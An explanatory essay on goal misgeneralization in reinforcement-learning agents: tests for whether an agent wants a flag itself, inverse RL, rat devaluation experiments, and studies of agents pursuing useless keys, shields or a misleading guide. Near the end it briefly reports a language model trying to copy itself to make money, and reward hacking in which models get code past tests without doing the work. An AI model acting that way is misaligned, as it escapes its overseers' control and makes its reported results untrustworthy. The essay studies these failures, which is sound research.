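Van Roy also recommends that agents keep learning about the reward while they act, and ask people for guidance when a mistake could be serious. He suggests that King Midas would have been better off if the genie had checked whether he wanted his food to turn to gold. If an agent hoards flags, developers could show people a minute of hoarding next to a minute of captures. People would probably prefer the captures, and the agent would learn to value holding the flag less. But someone has to notice the hoarding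 first, and Marklund and colleagues warn that after developers correct one such behaviour, the agent may turn to another instrumental goal that the reward still overvalues.

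## What evidence would show that an agent has learned to want the flag?

An agent that hoards the flag is fairly easy to notice because it stops scoring. An agent that wants the flag for its own sake but also carries it home is harder to detect. It plays ordinary matches much like an agent that wants to win, so watching more of them helps very little.

### Why ordinary matches can't settle it

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy the best one, and found that there are usually a great many. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result as follows. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

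(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for arriving in each state. P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a holds the corresponding probabilities when the agent takes action a instead, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the value of every state. So the condition requires the policy's choice to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that action a leads to.

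A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because then no action is better than any other. Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule it out. Experiments also cannot distinguish a reward from the same reward in different units, but that difference never affects what an agent does. Amin and Singh separate these cases from experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments the observer has seen. Wanting the flag and wanting to win are an example.

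Amin and Singh describe a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a second square, y, may carry a smaller reward, and the agent may choose routes through y whenever they are no longer than the others. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, then y must be rewarding too. In simulations on grids of 100 squares, where the highest reward was 10, the best method that used only one maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

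*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that even unlimited data on an optimal agent's behaviour leaves the reward almost unconstrained in situations the agent never visits. The data only rule out rewards high enough that the agent would have gone there. Ordinary matches never contain a flag that can't score, so they show almost nothing about what an agent would do with one. Combining data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

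No test of behaviour could remove all the ambiguity. As the previous section explained, a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. An agent that liked gaining the flag exactly as much as it disliked losing it could therefore play just like one that wanted only to win. Amin and Singh avoid this case by letting the reward depend only on the state the agent reaches. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that watching behaviour under two discount factors can help to identify the reward, but an observer can't change the discount factor of a finished policy without retraining it. The remaining ambiguity seems harmless, though, because a goal that never affects the agent's choices can't cause trouble.

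### Designing divergence tests

A divergence test is a situation designed so that pursuing the proxy and pursuing the final reward require different actions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes a similar approach to learning a person's reward, choosing environments one after another for a human expert to act in. Each demonstration takes up the expert's time, whereas a game agent can play thousands of test matches with little human effort, so the hard part is designing good ones.

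In Capture the Flag, holding the enemy flag also stops the opponents from scoring, which is the main difficulty in testing whether an agent wants the flag itself. A test has to remove this benefit, or an agent that only wants to win will still have a good reason to fetch the flag.

The agent's team starts one capture ahead. To make the opponents' flag worthless, developers change the rules so that the agent's team can no longer score, while the opponents can score whether or not their own flag is at its base. They also program the opponents to ignore its absence. Fetching the flag then achieves nothing, and the agent's team can win only by defending.

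**A worthless flag behind a detour.** The rules are the same, but a wall blocks the direct route to the flag. The agent can see the flag through a window in the wall, but has to turn away from it to get there.

The agent's team is one capture ahead with twelve seconds left. An opponent has taken the team's flag and is five seconds from scoring. The agent can intercept this opponent in three seconds. It could instead reach the enemy flag in ten seconds, but that would be too late to stop the capture or to score.

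The score is tied with eight seconds left, and the agent is carrying the flag six seconds from home. Off to one side, two opponents are about to tag its teammate. If the agent goes to help, the team will run out of time to win.

The predictions in the table assume that the agent understands its situation. The habit is a set of fixed rules, such as running towards a visible flag and heading home when carrying it.

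| Test | Agent wants to win | Agent wants the flag | Agent follows a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless flag | Defends | Fetches the flag | Fetches the flag |
| Worthless flag behind a detour | Defends | Takes the detour | Runs at the wall |
| Narrow lead | Stops the opponent | Goes for the enemy flag | Goes for the enemy flag if it is in view |
| Teammate in danger | Carries the flag home | Keeps the flag, and probably carries it home | Carries the flag home |

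The simplest test, the worthless flag, doesn't distinguish an agent that wants the flag from one that follows a habit. The detour test does, but only if the habit is as crude as the one assumed here. DeepMind's agents trained on maps with many walls, so their habits may well include going around walls. The detour test would therefore need a kind of obstacle that the agent hadn't met in training but had the skills to deal with.

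The teammate test checks for a different goal, which is keeping the teammate in play for its own sake. An agent with that goal would turn back. The three hypotheses about the flag all predict much the same behavior in this test, so it does little to distinguish them.

An agent that ignores a worthless flag might want captures, which this test makes impossible, rather than wins. Developers could separate these two goals by allowing captures as usual but awarding the match to the team with more tags. An agent that wanted captures would keep making them, while one that wanted to win would chase opponents.

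### Weighing a result

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe one way to test whether a policy is pursuing a goal at all. They calculate how likely its behaviour would be for an agent with a goal, averaged over many possible goals, and how likely it would be under a fixed rule, averaged over many possible rules. If the behaviour is more likely under the goals, they count the policy as goal-directed.

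Langosco and colleagues tested this method in a small grid world. One policy reliably went to the square where its target had been during training, although the target had moved. The method gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that this policy was goal-directed. It gave about 7 per cent for another policy, which had memorised a path and moved at random everywhere else. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide beforehand how likely each goal is. For a Quake match, an observer would have to rely on a short list of hypotheses and rough probabilities.

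Suppose that an observer considers only two hypotheses, that the agent wants the flag and that it wants to win, and thinks them equally likely. In the worthless-flag test, the observer expects an agent that wants the flag to fetch it 90 per cent of the time. An agent that wants to win might still fetch it 20 per cent of the time, for instance because it hasn't realised that the flag is worthless. The agent fetches the flag. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it wants the flag is now

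(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If the agent had left the flag alone, the probability would have fallen to about 0.11.

The figure of 82 per cent assumes that the agent isn't acting out of habit. If the observer starts with three equally likely hypotheses, and a habit would also make the agent fetch the flag 90 per cent of the time, the probabilities become 45 per cent for wanting the flag, 45 per cent for the habit and 10 per cent for wanting to win. The detour test better distinguishes wanting the flag from habit. Suppose an agent that wants the flag would take the detour 80 per cent of the time, one that wants to win 20 per cent and one that follows the habit 10 per cent. Starting again from equal odds, an observer who sees the agent take the detour should put about 73 per cent on wanting the flag and 9 per cent on the habit.

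### Does the agent know that the flag is worthless?

The biggest problem for these tests is that an agent may fetch a worthless flag because it believes the flag can score. In every training match, bringing the flag home under the right conditions led to a capture. An agent that wants to win and sees no sign that this has changed should keep fetching flags.

The narrow-lead test has a similar weakness. Jaderberg and colleagues say players can see their team, shield and flag status on screen, but don't list the match score or the clock. An agent without this information would have to remember the captures and keep track of the time. If it went for the enemy flag with twelve seconds left, it might just have lost track of the time.

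Repeating the test doesn't solve this. In the example with two hypotheses, suppose an agent that wants to win fetches the flag 5 per cent of the time if it knows the flag is worthless and 90 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The overall figure of 20 per cent then implies an 18 per cent chance that it doesn't know. But if it doesn't know in one match, it probably won't know in the next, so it will keep fetching the flag just as an agent that wants the flag would. Repeating the test therefore can't raise the probability that the agent wants the flag above 85 per cent. If the chance that the agent doesn't know is 50 per cent, the limit is 67 per cent. An observer who treated ten fetches as independent evidence would wrongly be almost certain that the agent wants the flag.

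To get past this limit, the observer needs evidence about what the agent knows. A linear probe might show that the network contains the information that the flag can't score, but the policy might not use that information. It would be better to teach the agent about the change and then use some other behaviour to check that it has learned this.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have a test of this kind for animals. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. A rat might press because it wants the food, or out of habit when the lever is present. To find out which, the experimenters changed how much the rats valued the food.

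Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains the standard design. After the rats have learned to press the lever for food, the experimenters give them the food separately and then make them ill with an injection, so they develop an aversion to it. Control rats get the same food and injections, but on different days, so they don't connect the two. All the rats can then press the lever again, but it no longer delivers food. If the rats with the aversion press less than the control rats, they were pressing to get the food. If they press just as much, they were acting out of habit, even though they would refuse the food.

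Before the test, and away from the lever, the rats learn that the food is bad. No food arrives during the test, so they can't learn then that pressing now produces something unpleasant. A rat that presses less must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever produces the food and that the food is bad.

Experimenters can also check whether the aversion took hold. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, animals with the aversion kept pressing the lever as much as the controls did, but made fewer visits to the place where the food arrives. They had evidently learned that the food was bad, so ignorance couldn't explain the pressing.

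Long training does not always produce a habit. In experiments that Bouton describes, rats could earn food by pressing a lever only while a tone was sounding. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, they still pressed less when the food lost its value, which suggests that pressing had not become a habit. In other set-ups, about 360 rewards are enough to create one. In one comparison, the result depended on how predictable the food was. Rats that earned food during every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned it during only half of the tones did not. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* likewise notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. Training an agent for 450,000 matches is therefore not enough to show that its flag runs are habitual. Bouton attributes the effect of predictability to a loss of attention, which may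 have no counterpart in a neural network.

### Adapting the method to the flag

Developers could run a similar test with two identical copies of a trained agent. They place each copy next to its own flag several times, with the enemy flag already in its hands. One copy scores as usual when it touches its own flag, but nothing happens when the other does. Neither copy runs to the enemy base during this lesson, just as the rats don't press the lever while they learn about the food. Both copies then play the worthless-flag test, with the learning algorithm switched off and no rewards in the agent's input. Developers can repeat this with many pairs of copies and compare how often each group fetches the flag. Since the copies start out the same, any consistent difference must come from the lesson.

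If the agent wants to win, the copies that saw captures fail should fetch the flag less often. An agent that wants the flag, or follows a habit, should fetch it as often as before. Continued fetching therefore doesn't indicate a habit the way continued pressing does in the experiment with rats, because the lesson removes the flag's use as a means without making the flag itself unpleasant. An agent that wants the flag for its own sake has no reason to stop. Adding the detour would help distinguish this agent from one with a habit. Researchers have also applied devaluation to rats running mazes, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*, so the method isn't limited to actions as simple as pressing a lever.

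The test should take place in familiar surroundings. Bouton reports that habits depend more on context than goal-directed actions do, and that a change of context can restore goal-directed behaviour in animals. If trained agents are similar, a very unusual map might interrupt a habit and make the agent seem more goal-directed than it usually is.

However, DeepMind's agents might fail to learn from the lesson no matter how much they wanted to win. With the learning algorithm switched off, an agent can store what it has learned only in its memory, and probably only until the match ends. DeepMind's agents had such a memory, but the rules for captures never changed during training, so the agents never had to notice a change.

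Developers could switch the learning algorithm back on during the lesson, but then they might change the goal they are trying to measure. A learning algorithm doesn't keep what an agent knows separate from what it wants. If the agent stopped fetching flags after thousands of unrewarded captures, it might have learned that flags no longer score, or training might have weakened its desire for them.

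A better solution might be to train the agent beforehand to use information about the rules. For example, developers could add other objects that teams can carry home, such as crystals and balls, and display a sign at the start of each match showing which objects score. During training, the sign would always include the flag. In the test, it would leave the flag out for the first time. An agent that had learned what the sign means could then infer that the flag is worthless, even though training had never punished it for fetching one. However, the agent might have learned to read the sign only for crystals and balls.

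With either method, developers need a check like the rats' visits to the food. They could put the agent beside its own flag again, carrying the enemy flag, with an opponent nearby to tag. If the agent no longer touches its own flag, it has probably learned that captures don't work. If it still crosses the map to fetch the enemy flag, not knowing this is no longer a good explanation. For an agent rewarded only for captures, developers could also check whether the critic's estimate when the agent is holding the flag is lower after the lesson. A lower estimate would show that the network reflected the change, though perhaps not that the policy did.

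### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks evidence that an agent wants the flag for its own sake, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can tell from the network's activity who has the flag | The network contains this information | Whether the policy uses it |
| The agent reliably fetches the flag in ordinary matches | The agent is able to get the flag | Whether it wants the flag, wants to win or follows a habit |
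| The agent fetches a worthless flag | Something other than an informed wish to win is at work | Whether it knows the flag is worthless, and whether it is following a habit |
| The agent takes an unfamiliar route to a worthless flag, and other behaviour shows that it knows the flag is worthless | The agent wants the flag for its own sake | Whether a more flexible habit, or a goal nobody thought of, would do the same |
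| In such a test, an edit to the network changes what the agent pursues, as researchers predicted | The edited part of the network helps to produce the pursuit of the flag | Whether the edit also changed something else |

The order of the first two rows is debatable, since neither result does much to distinguish the hypotheses. The most important step seems to be from a worthless flag to one that the agent knows is worthless, because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the agent mistakenly believes the flag is useful.

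Editing an agent's internals can reveal more than testing its behaviour because it lets researchers examine the process that produces the behaviour. But researchers need to predict what the edit will leave unchanged as well as what it will change, since damaging the agent's ability to navigate would also stop it fetching flags. An edit made during an ordinary match wouldn't show whether the flag is a means or an end, because the agent needs to pursue it in both cases. The most useful edit might be to the agent's information about whether the flag can score. If researchers could change this directly, they wouldn't have to teach the agent that the flag no longer scores. They could predict that an agent that wants to win will leave the flag alone, and that one that wants the flag will fetch it anyway.

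## Do agents keep pursuing an intermediate goal after it stops paying?

In several simple games, agents have kept pursuing an intermediate goal after it became useless. In the experiments closest to the worthless-flag test, from 2022, researchers trained agents in games where an object or routine reliably led to reward, then changed the games so that it no longer did and observed the agents without further training. Later studies replicated some of the results and tested ways to prevent the behavior. The evidence from language-model agents is newer and harder to interpret, because a language model can pick up a goal from its instructions as well as from its training.

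### Keys with nothing to open

Langosco and colleagues put an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by walking over it. Reaching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up one key. Only opening a chest earned a reward. A key is therefore like the flag for an agent rewarded only for captures, since it earns nothing by itself but the agent can't score without it.

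The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so an agent that collected every key it saw never made a mistake. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half of the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The detour delayed its reward, which lowered its discounted return.

The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is already carrying. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those keys, leaving chests unopened. Since it already had them, this looks more like an attraction to anything that resembles a key than a desire to have keys, although an agent that wanted keys and mistook the display for part of the maze would do the same.

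In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built their own version of the game, in which a mouse explores a 13-by-13 maze. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while the test levels had ten keys and three chests. After ordinary training, the mouse did well on levels with three keys and ten chests. On the test levels, it scored poorly on the true reward but well on the proxy of collecting keys. Its input included the whole maze and its inventory, so it had enough information to compare the numbers of keys and chests.

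### Shields with no monsters

In the keys experiment, some keys were still useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an intermediate goal that became completely useless. Their agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield when a monster catches it, the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns no points, so shields are useful only while monsters remain.

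The researchers trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, then tested them all on 200 steps. Monsters are almost always on the grid during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had hardly ever seen a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

The agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on episodes of 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests they had stopped trying to get them. The results for each episode length are averages over eight of ten training runs, leaving out the best and worst, so they don't depend on one odd agent.

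This parallels the flag more closely than the other early experiments do, because training never rewarded the shield itself and the agent could see that the monsters had gone. But the agents with short training didn't ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place them somewhere between an agent that prefers shields to apples only when there are monsters and one that always prefers shields. They may have had the mixture of goals described in the opening section, or they may have only roughly learned a rule about monsters.

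### A guide who leads the wrong way

Another of Shah and colleagues' examples concerns a routine instead of an object. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. Training sometimes includes a second player, controlled by a program, that visits the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow this guide and to remember the order after the guide left. Following the guide earned no reward in itself, although training included a separate exercise in predicting where the guide was.

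The researchers then replaced the guide with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, received repeated penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent receives its past reward as an input, so it had information about each penalty and could in principle have stopped following the guide and tried other orders.

The grid with the monsters was designed to show the problem, but Shah and colleagues came across this behaviour in a system that other researchers had built for a different purpose. They say that many of their other examples were constructed deliberately, so those examples provide little evidence about how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice.

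### A coin that has moved

The best-known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

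The end of the level is a proxy for the coin, but reaching it isn't a means of getting the coin in the way that a key is a means of opening a chest. CoinRun is therefore less relevant to the flag than the other experiments. But it has led to more follow-up work, including a test of whether the agent pursues the coin at all.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than it would have if it had ignored the coin completely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent scored nearly the same whether or not it could see the coin. So the agents largely or entirely ignored the coin, although they had never earned a reward without touching it.

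Langosco and colleagues also compared the policy with the critic. Across 950 images from different parts of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore seemed to have learned a proxy too. To test whether it had learned the same proxy as the policy, the researchers let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level.

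The critic gave its highest estimate when the agent was just in front of the wall, but the agent kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got that far. If the policy had been pursuing the position the critic valued most, the agent would have stopped there or turned back. The policy had apparently learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Similarly, a critic that valued the flag would be poor evidence that the policy was pursuing the flag.

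### How much variety is enough?

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels, the agent skipped it much less often in the test. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins wherever they were.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of such levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent and found that the share an agent needs depends on the game. In the game with keys and chests, ordinary training produced agents that collected too many keys unless about 10 per cent of training levels had more keys than chests. The figure was similar in a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner. In a third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough.

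They also proved that a small share of divergence tests may not be enough. The proof assumes that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that a proportion α of training levels are divergence tests, and that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy gets the best possible return on the other levels and falls short by at most 1 on each divergence test, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training could produce this policy. The proof doesn't establish how likely that is, which depends on what the network learns most easily.

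Their proposed remedy is to choose training levels according to regret. The regret of a policy on a level is

regret = best possible expected return − the policy's expected return

A second program, called the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and gives the agent more of them. In the earlier example, where fetching the flag was a mistake in 1 match in 100, an agent that always fetched it lost an average of 0.003 wins per match. An adversary that selected only the matches where fetching was a mistake would raise this loss to 0.3.

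Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the adversary always finds the worst levels, a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels, including one of only divergence tests. Real adversaries don't always find the worst levels. The simpler of the two methods in the study could only replay levels that had already appeared in training. The other could also edit levels, but in the main experiments its edits never turned an ordinary level into a divergence test.

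Both methods did better than ordinary training in the corner maze, where a 1 per cent share of divergence tests in training was enough for every version. With exact calculations of regret, the editing method worked in all three games at every non-zero share the researchers tried. When the share was zero, it could succeed only if its edits could create divergence tests.

With keys and chests, however, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when the adversary had to estimate regret. Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can solve each level. Without one, the adversary used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level as its estimate of the best possible return. On levels with many keys and few chests, the agent seldom did well by chance, so this estimate was too low and the agent's regret seemed small. The same thing could happen in the flag game if an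 agent could win by leaving the flag alone but has never done so.

The method also requires the reward to be correct in the unusual levels. This is easy to arrange for chests, but if developers set the reward wrongly in those levels, they would train the agent more intensively on their mistake.

Another approach lets the agent work out a better reward after the change. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels where the coin had moved, using its own estimate of the reward instead of any reward from the game. It then reached the coin in 71.7 per cent of new levels, 16.2 percentage points more than a baseline agent. The ordinary agent beat the same baseline by 3.6 points.

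### What retraining leaves behind

If an agent has learned the wrong goal, developers can also train it on a new one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what happens to the old goal. The agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers trained 12 agents on a single object, then made 96 copies of them and trained each copy on a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

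Brown and Young tested the agents' preferences by putting them in mazes with two objects and recording which one they reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training. After the second stage, agents still tended to go for objects that shared a colour or shape with their first goal, even when the second goal had neither.

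If the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's attraction to that feature, and the agent learned less about what was new in the second goal. For example, an agent trained to fetch red crosses and then red rings would tend to value redness more and rings less than if the first goal had shared nothing with the second. Swapping the order of the two stages could change the agent's final preferences.

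This persistence is less surprising given that the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal. The agent never reached the old object and found that it gave no reward, so training didn't push it to unlearn the old preference, except where that preference interfered with the new task. The first object was also rewarded directly when the agent learned to pursue it, so it wasn't an intermediate goal. Still, the result suggests that developers couldn't rely on removing an agent's preference for flags by training it on matches without them.

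Training that does punish the old behaviour can correct it, but the correction may come late. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. The agent learned continuously, with no separate training and test periods. As it became more skilful, it usually cut down all the trees and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut them all down and could never recover. Cutting down trees was the rewarded act here, not an intermediate goal, but an agent that had learned to collect too many flags could go through a similar period of low reward.

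### Were the agents merely confused?

Agents sometimes break down in situations they haven't met before, so one could object that these agents did too and weren't pursuing anything. When Shah and colleagues turned the follower's view upside down, for example, the follower got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. They call this capability misgeneralization, because the agent has lost the skills it would need for any goal.

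The agents that collected keys and shields still had their skills, since they found their way to objects through mazes and grids they had never seen. This also counts against the crudest kind of habit, such as repeating a memorised series of moves. These agents routinely went around walls, unlike the agent in the previous section's detour test, which followed a simple habit and ran into one.

Brown and Young's results also help to show whether the agents are confused, since a confused agent should make inconsistent choices. They gave each object a score for each agent and used the logistic function to turn the difference between two scores into a probability, as reward models do with people's choices between clips. A difference of 1 means that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88 per cent. They estimated the scores from three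 quarters of the pairs. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects that they had never seen together.

But a consistent ranking doesn't show that the agents wanted the objects, because a set of reflexes that pull more strongly towards crosses than towards rings would also produce one. The preferences depended a good deal on appearance, usually more on shape than on colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, colour mattered more, and an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. What the agents learned to pursue evidently depended on which features their networks picked up most readily.

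A more serious form of the objection is that the agents had a sensible goal and a false belief. Perhaps the agent in the grid wanted points and thought that more monsters were coming. The experiments differ in how much information the agents had:

| Experiment | What the agent's input showed | What the agent might still have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and chests (2025 version) | All the keys and chests, and the agent's inventory | That the extra keys open nothing |
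| Shields | The whole grid, without monsters | That no more monsters will come |
| Wrong guide | A penalty after each wrong sphere | That the penalties mean the guide is unreliable |
| CoinRun | The coin, when it was on screen | That the reward came from the coin and not from reaching the end |

In the first three cases, the agent could observe the relevant facts but may not have understood what they implied, because training had never required it to. For example, an agent whose guide has always been right has no experience of what to do when the guide is wrong. As with the flag, we would need some other behaviour to show that the agent knew the means had become useless, like the visits to the food in the experiments with rats. These studies didn't include such a check.

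CoinRun is different because it isn't clear what the agent's mistake would be. Training gave it no evidence that the coin mattered and the end of the level didn't, so it could reasonably have concluded that either one mattered. And a policy that doesn't represent reward can't have a mistaken belief about it. For such a policy, "it wrongly thinks the end of the level is rewarded" and "it wants to reach the end of the level" may describe the same behaviour equally well.

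*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concludes that the examples published by then established only behavioural goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agents acted as if they had the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the agent could pursue the intended goal in the new situation and that its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The agent does not have to represent or desire that other goal.

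The review also suggests that the distinction may not matter if a capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal. This seems right for judging how much harm the agent does in situations researchers have already tested, but it is less convincing for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that wants shields should find new ways to get them when the old ones fail, while an agent with a false belief about monsters should stop collecting shields once it learns the truth.

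On balance, the experiments with keys and shields show that agents can learn to pursue an intermediate goal and keep pursuing it when it no longer helps. They only moderately support the idea that the agents wanted keys or shields for their own sake, because a flexible habit would also explain the behavior well. The follower showed the same persistence, and it clearly wasn't seeking reward, at least not competently, because it received penalties along the way and kept doing what brought more of them.

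### Goals from training and goals from a prompt

A language model can acquire an intermediate goal in two ways. Training may change its weights so that it tends to pursue something in many situations, or the model may infer from a task in its prompt that it needs a key to open a door. The second kind of goal normally lasts only as long as the task. It shows that the model can plan, but not that training has made it tend to pursue keys in other situations.

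Even a goal that comes from the prompt can persist after it stops being useful. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, so the computer always asked the user for two values before it gave the answer. Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when an expression had no unknowns, it often asked a needless question before answering. Given 6 + 2, for instance, it asked what 6 was, although its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables.

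Asking for values is a means to evaluating the expression, but Gopher kept asking when this served no purpose. It had picked up the routine from the ten examples, without any weight changes or reward. It was probably continuing a pattern, so the result does not show reward-seeking or an intermediate goal learned in training.

A more recent experiment resembles the one with keys and chests. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key in place.

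The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in almost all of them, and about 97 per cent of its moves were the best available. Three quarters of the rest took it closer to the key. In a third version, where one of two equally short routes to the goal had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

These figures probably overstate the key's attraction a little. The model picks up a key automatically when it enters the square, so some of the 17 per cent may have been accidental pickups on a direct route. A random wrong move would also bring the model closer to the key perhaps about half the time. To tell whether the key attracted the model to one of the two routes, we would need to know how often it took that route without the key. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids without the key, but they report how much the paths overlapped,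 about 66 per cent on average, rather than how often the model took each route. Two runs on the same grid would differ somewhat anyway, because the model chooses its moves partly at random. The model reached the goal slightly less often when the key was there, in 71 per cent of runs instead of 76, but with about 100 runs of each kind this difference could easily be chance.

The useless key probably had some effect, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning had made keys valuable to the model. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, which might have suggested that the key mattered, and the model's training text will have included many descriptions of games where players should pick up keys. The model's behavior is best described as distraction by something that is usually useful. The experiment isn't evidence of reward-seeking either, since the key brought no reward and the model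 wasn't learning from rewards.

### Drifting away from an instruction

The model in the grid had only a short task. Over longer tasks, an agent may drift away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, call this goal drift and measure it by comparing the agent's behavior with a neutral baseline. They tested for drift when the agent's surroundings offered competing goals and after the agent had pursued another goal as a means to an end.

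The second case is close to the question about the flag. Suppose an agent is instructed to pursue an aim that costs money, so it starts by building up profits. Once it has enough, it should turn to the aim itself. If it keeps increasing its profits, it is still pursuing an intermediate goal that it no longer needs.

All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and when something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. Some kept to their instructions much better than others. The researchers also looked for the cause, and found evidence that agents become more prone to matching patterns as the text they are working from gets longer. After a hundred decisions in favour of profit, for example, an agent may favour profit again because that continues the pattern.

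*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) follows up this work and argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. In both cases, the natural explanation for the drift is the agent's context. The agent's weights don't change during a task, so drift in that time doesn't show that training instilled the new goal. One could check this by restarting the agent with the same instructions and a short summary of the situation instead of the full record. The new goal should mostly disappear if it came from the record, but return if it came from training.

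### Training that changes what a model pursues

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) asks whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In one example, a model that was supposed to make money tried to copy itself. More copies could well help with making money, so the model may have worked this out from the task. Because the model still had a reason to copy itself, the example can't show whether it would continue without one. If models with more reinforcement learning choose such means more often, training may have made them more likely to look for means in general, without making them value a particular one.

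A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, for example by getting a program to pass its tests without doing what the tests are meant to check. This differs from pursuing an intermediate goal after it stops being useful, because the hack still earns reward, at least in training. A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues examined the effects of reward hacking in the company's own production training. Brown and Young cite it among several studies in which language models developed unexpected and often worrying behaviour, particularly after further training on new objectives.

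Hacking that a model learned in training is better evidence of a trained tendency than behavior within a single prompt. It is also closer to reward-seeking than collecting useless keys is, because the model does what scores well at the expense of the task. But a model could learn particular tricks without wanting a high score, just as an agent can learn to pick up keys without wanting chests to open. Distinguishing the two would require changing the scoring so that the old tricks failed and new ones worked. A model that wanted the score should then look for the new tricks, while one that had only learned habits should keep trying the old ones.

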